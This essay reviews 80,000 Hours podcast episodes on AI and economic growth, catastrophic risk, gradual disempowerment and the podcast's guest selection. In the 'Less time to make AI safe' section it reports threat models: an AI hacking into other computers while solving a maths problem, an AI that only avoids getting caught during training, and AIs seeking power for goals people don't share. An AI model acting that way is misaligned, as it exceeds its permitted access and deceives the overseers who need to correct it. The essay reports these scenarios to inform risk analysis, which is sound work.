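Most economists expect much less. Webb told Rodriguez and colleagues that nearly all the leading academic economists on the IGM Economic Experts Panel said AI would not have a really big effect on GDP in the near future, and thought it might match the internet at best. They had seen growth slow since the 1950s despite the computer. In 1963 the US labour secretary warned that computers would soon throw workers onto a "human slag heap". Computers did take over much of the work he had in mind, but it took about 50 years.

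The panel was answering a question about the near future, so its members could agree with Davidson about what happens after AGI. Shulman doubts that many do. He said the vast majority of economists see almost no chance that growth will speed up even as much as it did in the Industrial Revolution, though most of their own growth models produce explosive growth if machines can replace workers.

Webb is more optimistic than most economists. He expects AI to greatly speed up research and have a huge effect on GDP over the coming decades, but he doubts that output will grow by 30% a year indefinitely. Davidson doesn't expect that either, because he thinks technology will eventually reach physical limits. Fifty years of 30% growth would make the economy about 500,000 times larger. They disagree more about whether growth could reach 30% at all, and whether it could stay there for, say, a decade.

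Webb's main objection is that growth models usually assume an invention raises output as soon as someone thinks of it. But doctors first have to agree to use a new treatment, and companies have to reorganise around a new machine. Rodriguez replied, as she thought Davidson would, that people who resist a tool will come round within five or ten years, or retire. Webb agreed, but said AI would have made 20 years' worth of further inventions by then, and a new set of people would have to accept those. He thought there would always be "humans in the way" of the next invention, however many came before it.

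His reply doesn't by itself show that growth will be slower, because a constant delay postpones explosive growth without reducing it. Suppose every invention takes 20 years to reach the economy. If research becomes ten times faster in 2030, then from 2050 on, new technology will reach the economy ten times faster than before.

Growth would be permanently slower only if there were a limit to how much change people could absorb at once. If AI produces 100 useful inventions a year for hospitals and a hospital can adopt only ten, the backlog grows every year and progress depends on how fast the hospital can adopt them. Webb's examples of professions and workplaces make such a limit plausible. But it would hold back progress less than those numbers suggest, because the hospital could pick the best ten, or wait and skip several generations of a technology. Davidson also thought very capable AI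 might require less reorganisation, since it could understand a whole job and fit in with the way people already work.

Webb's objection is strongest where people have to accept the result, as in medicine and teaching. It is weaker for a robot factory that sells to other robot factories, because few people there need to change their habits. Governments could still block such factories, but Shulman expects some country to accept them for the money, as Dubai did with rapid construction, and thinks its rivals would then feel pressure to follow.

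Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, as MIT Sloan reported in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (September 2026). Downloads did not rise to match. If writing code were about 36% of the work of producing a release, and nothing else got faster, making it 2.8 times as fast would raise releases by 30%. The pattern looks much like that of the radiologist's day, though some of the extra code may have been less useful.

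These findings support Webb's view that speeding up one task has a limited effect. They are weaker evidence against Davidson, because he expects AI to speed up the remaining tasks too, and because an AI company can use a better training method without persuading anyone to download it. Still, AI research has steps besides writing code, such as choosing experiments and waiting for results, so anyone who infers the speed of research from the amount of code a company writes is likely to overestimate it.

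### How much of the dispute is about GDP

Webb suspected that he and Davidson disagreed partly about measurement. He cited the economist Robert Gordon's point that going from an outdoor toilet to a flushing one is a huge improvement that a country can make only once. Webb said AI could leave the world "quite unrecognisable" without GDP rising by 30% a year.

GDP growth weights each product by how much people spend on it. If legal advice makes up 2% of spending and AI doubles the amount people get, that adds about two percentage points to growth. If advice then becomes so cheap that it makes up only 0.1% of spending, the next doubling adds a tenth of a point, however useful it is. Davidson told Rodriguez something similar, and he counts tasks at their 2020 value for this reason. Otherwise, he said, AI could do almost everything and still seem to be doing nothing.

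The disagreement is only partly about measurement, because Shulman also predicts things that don't depend on prices. Capturing 5% to 10% of the sunlight that reaches Earth would mean using hundreds of times as much energy as people use now. If energy use and the number of working robots started doubling every year, Webb would have been too cautious, whatever happened to GDP.

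## How the podcast relates economics to catastrophic risk

Webb leaves catastrophe out of his economic forecast. Davidson and Shulman think rapid growth would make a catastrophe more likely, and Duvenaud thinks people could lose control of their future even if AI does what its operators want.

### What Webb's forecast leaves out

Near the end of Webb's interview, Rodriguez asked what would still worry him if people could make AI safe and prevent its misuse. He replied that he had been talking only about the economy and setting aside a war between the United States and China, an AI takeover, another pandemic and an asteroid strike. He said a forecast for 2020 that looked only at the economy would have missed Covid in the same way.

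Webb was hopeful about the economy because he trusted democracies to slow change down until people could manage it. He was less sure that other kinds of government would, and he was "probably quite pessimistic" about war and about whether democracy would survive. If democracy fails, the slowdown he was counting on may not happen, which weakens his economic forecast more than he acknowledged.

He also saw that slow adoption offers no protection against misuse. A hospital can't use a new tool until doctors, managers and regulators agree, but one malicious person can use a dangerous tool without asking anybody. If a tool needs approval from five groups, and each independently has an 80% chance of agreeing, the tool has a 33% chance of being approved. If 1,000 people have access to a dangerous model, and each has a 0.1% chance of causing a disaster with it, also independently, there is a 63%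 chance that at least one of them will.

Webb thought governments could act quickly against such dangers. He believed the US government had classified nuclear research almost overnight, and said it could do the same to AI research. But he thought campaigning for drastic action was risky because nobody could predict how governments would respond. For example, safety rules might also keep new companies from building models like the ones already on sale. With only three or so providers, prices would stay high and the benefits would spread slowly. He thought governments might then cap AI companies' prices, as they do for water companies.

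### Less time to make AI safe

Davidson told 80,000 Hours in 2023 that he would put the chance of AI taking control of society by 2070 at close to 20%. A year earlier, after spending a morning on the question, he had estimated a little over 10%. He had since come to expect powerful AI sooner, which would leave people less time to prepare.

Slower AI progress gives developers more chances to learn from failures. In Davidson's story about the maths problem, the AI starts by hacking into other computers. Its developers might notice a small hack and correct the behaviour if the AI improves over several years, but they get few such chances if it goes from well below human ability to far above it in one year. Rewarding good behaviour may not be enough, because an AI that cares about people and one that only avoids getting caught can behave the same way in training.

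Davidson expected that once AI could do AI companies' research, it would improve about a thousandfold in a year unless there was a coordinated slowdown. He thought that if the billions of AIs he foresaw by then wanted power for goals that people didn't share, it would be too late to stop them.

Slow adoption elsewhere in the economy wouldn't reduce the danger much, because the danger comes from how fast AI improves inside a few companies, and Webb's doctors and lawyers have little control over that. So Davidson could be right about the danger even if Webb is right about growth.

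In November 2026, 80,000 Hours covered a review by the evaluation group METR, which spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic. METR found that the company's AI was improving twice as fast as the year before, largely because AI was doing the work of improving it. The podcast also released lectures by Paul Christiano, a former head of safety at the US government's main AI agency. He put the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 50% if developers took the fastest and easiest route.

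Shulman's scenario suggests why governments might refuse to slow down. In 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI*, a country that slows down could lose power to rivals whose economies become ten, then a hundred, then a thousand times as large as its own. Shulman expects military output to grow along with industry. Faster growth makes a pause more useful, but it also leaves the country that pauses further behind. At 3% annual growth, an equal rival would pull 9% ahead of a country that stood still for three years. If economies doubled every year, the rival would be eight times as large after the same pause.

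A country with a much larger economy might still be unable to dominate one with nuclear weapons. In a 2026 episode of The 80,000 Hours Podcast, Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani argued that AGI probably wouldn't end mutually assured destruction, in which each side can answer a nuclear attack with a devastating one of its own. But a government that wasn't sure of this might race to build AGI anyway.

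### When the state no longer needs its people

Gradual disempowerment means people losing influence over the economy and the state, without a sudden takeover, because nobody needs their work. Duvenaud, who coauthored a paper with that title, told 80,000 Hours that it could happen even if AI faithfully followed instructions.

He starts from the claim that Western states have treated people well for two or three centuries because those states needed them, and that giving people freedom and property was the best way to make a country grow. He cites Allan Dafoe's account of Prussia, which began educating ordinary people in the 1700s because armies with muskets had become more effective than knights. The elite resisted, but military competition left them little choice.

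AI would remove that need. Economists often reply that people can always find work at some wage, even if machines are better at everything. Duvenaud accepts this in principle, but thinks involving people could be more trouble than their work is worth. Employers don't want to hire 12-year-olds, for example, even for a dollar an hour. Once machines are safer than surgeons, even a hospital that preferred human surgeons would look reckless for using one.

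A state that doesn't depend on its people's work has less reason to educate them or share power with them. It may also have new reasons to restrict them. If everyone lives on a state income, people get richer by campaigning for a larger share, and without jobs they have plenty of time to campaign. Duvenaud expects governments to find this intolerable. Protesters would also have less leverage. Canadian truckers protested a pandemic vaccine rule by driving to the capital and honking for weeks, but in an automated economy people wouldn't have trucks to protest with.

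Wiblin asked why people's own AIs wouldn't warn them in time. Duvenaud called such warnings the biggest reason for hope. But people have seen wars coming and failed to stop them, and he doubted that governments would let citizens use AI that was very good at organising against them.

Wiblin also suggested that people would own the machines and collect the profits. Duvenaud replied that English aristocrats owned the land before the Industrial Revolution and still missed out on most of the new wealth. Wiblin remained unsure that competition between countries would be fierce enough to make elected leaders take away people's rights. He argued that people would still have money and a strong interest in defending themselves. Duvenaud agreed that governments might coordinate to avoid the worst outcomes.

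Duvenaud's claim about history needs more support. Slave owners needed labour too, and they got it by force. A government that needs its farmers and soldiers has to feed them, as he said of North Korea, but it doesn't have to let them vote. By his own account, people in the West benefited because free workers produced more. AI would end that advantage, but laws and democratic habits might last without it.

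### Elections that no longer matter

Hadshar told 80,000 Hours that labour gives people leverage that nobody can seize, because they can refuse to work. Running a huge company or staging a coup also takes the cooperation of many people. AI could let a small group do either largely with machines, and anyone with more money could quickly get more machines.

She compared this to the resource curse. Governments that get most of their revenue from oil or diamonds often treat their people badly, since they don't depend on taxing them. Norway has remained a healthy democracy despite its oil, perhaps because its institutions were already strong, which would be good news for today's democracies. But by Hadshar's figures, Norway gets only about 30% of its revenue from oil, compared with about 70% in the Gulf states and 90% in Equatorial Guinea. If this lower share is what protected Norway, a country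 that got nearly all its revenue from AI would be in danger even with strong institutions. Norway had both strong institutions and a lower share of oil revenue, so we can't tell from its example which one protected it.

Qureshi objected that retired and unemployed people can vote, so people must have political rights for reasons besides their work. Hadshar agreed, but said that most of the world doesn't live in a democracy and that AI could change people's beliefs quickly. Qureshi also found it hard to believe that Americans would give up rights they had fought for. Hadshar didn't expect them to lose the vote, but she imagined elections in which AI companies influence who can stand and the candidates compete to offer the best handouts. She expected governments to share some of the new wealth, but people who live on handouts can't go on strike.

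When Qureshi pointed out that armies adopt new technology slowly, Hadshar said this made her more worried. She argued that the Manhattan Project took only a few years, and that an army that waits and then rushes won't have learned to check what it is buying. Qureshi also quoted her as doubting that checks and balances which evolved "to work at human speeds" would hold up against AI.

Webb trusts democracies, and the people who get in the way of change, to keep it manageable. But doctors can resist automation partly because hospitals can't run without them. If Duvenaud and Hadshar are right, automation would weaken the groups that Webb expects to slow it down. Duvenaud thinks voters will keep electing politicians who promise to protect jobs, and that those politicians will keep failing. Professions also have legal powers, such as deciding who may practise, and a law can stay in force after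 the people it protects are no longer needed. Doctors and lawyers could use their influence, while they still have it, to strengthen such laws.

### Todd's advice on jobs and catastrophe

Todd told 80,000 Hours in May 2026 that unemployment of around 10% was quite likely, partly because AI is improving quickly. If AI can do 0.5% of a job this year and its share grows eightfold annually, it will do 4% next year, 32% the year after, and all of it the year after that, so workers get little warning. He still thought technologists were too quick to predict mass unemployment. In a model by the research group Epoch AI, wages rise tenfold and crash only several years after AI can do every task. If AI never gets beyond 99% of tasks, wages keep rising.

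He advised people to learn skills that are hard to automate, that make AI more useful, that other people can't pick up quickly, and that produce things society wants much more of. He wouldn't tell a student who could become a consultant to retrain as a plumber, because the pay gap is still large.

Todd advises people who want to do good to prioritize preventing catastrophe. He recommends working to keep AI under control and to stop it from concentrating power, and says the field needs managers, lawyers and writers as well as researchers. He also wants the public to support a pause, even for a year or two, if AI starts rapidly improving itself. He thinks a new graduate may do more good by preparing for AGI in the 2030s, because someone with ten years' experience in government could have 10 or 100 times as much influence. People who are already established, he says, can focus on the next few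 years.

Qureshi pointed out to Todd that AI may soon automate many of the research jobs he recommends. Todd replied that the part of such a job that still needs a human becomes more valuable until AI can do the whole job, and that people could change jobs then.

He saw little point in asking which jobs will survive for 40 years. Either AI will have caused an existential catastrophe, he said, or society will probably be 100 or 1,000 times richer and will meet everyone's material needs. This leaves out two possibilities he takes seriously elsewhere. AI progress could stall for decades, in which case a 40-year plan would matter as much as ever. People could also be comfortable but powerless, as Hadshar fears.

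Todd's reassurance about inequality is also too quick. He said that if the world became 100 times wealthier and billionaires 1,000 times wealthier, an ordinary person would still be 100 times richer. But if billionaires start with 5% of all wealth, everyone else ends up only about 53 times richer, and if billionaires start with 10%, they end up with everything.

### Who gets invited

Webb was the only economist among the eight people the hosts interviewed at length for the main episodes on work, growth and power. From December 2025 to early June 2026, 80,000 Hours released 15 new long interviews, none with an economist. Economists appeared in an April compilation, but it was about global health.

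Webb expects more from AI than most economists do, so listeners hear the profession's usual view mainly from someone who thinks it is too cautious.

Four of the 14 guests in Wiblin and Rodriguez's 2025 compilation have worked for Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which is the largest funder of 80,000 Hours. They are Davidson, Ajeya Cotra, Lewis Bollard and Holden Karnofsky, who cofounded the organisation. When Karnofsky appeared in 2023, 80,000 Hours told listeners about the funding and about his marriage to the president of Anthropic. When Wiblin and Rodriguez introduced Davidson that year, they named his employer but didn't mention that it funded the show.

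The podcast's reliance on a small circle of colleagues is a likelier source of bias than its funder. Hadshar and Davidson have worked together at the research organisation Forethought, and Todd, who cofounded 80,000 Hours, cites Forethought's forecasts. Nothing in these episodes suggests that the funder chose the guests or influenced what they said. The colleagues also disagree at times. Hadshar, for example, thinks Davidson puts too much emphasis on sudden power grabs.

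Some listeners want to hear from people outside this circle. In reply to the 2025 staff update, one suggested AI researchers with very different views of AGI, including François Chollet, Richard Sutton and Yann LeCun, arguing that even someone who is 95% sure can learn from a brilliant opponent. A member of the 80,000 Hours team agreed that it was crucial to cover things that were actually different, and the team hoped to try debates. Rodriguez had already told Webb that she wanted him and Davidson on the show together, and the 2025 compilation included both.

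The podcast has aired other disagreements since. In June 2026 Rohin Shah, head of AGI safety at Google DeepMind, said there was no particularly compelling argument that AI would end up with catastrophically wrong goals by default. In November, 80,000 Hours shared another podcast's interview with Jeremie Harris, who coauthored a report on AI risk for the US State Department. He accused Open Philanthropy of discouraging outsiders from briefing Washington, and said the groups it funded told it what it wanted to hear. The team said his views were new to them and usefully provocative, though not everyone would remember the history as he did. Sharing the interview shows that the podcast will air criticism of its funder. But Harris also said he had expected everyone to be dead by now, so his interview doesn't give listeners the view of an economist who thinks growth will stay near 3%.
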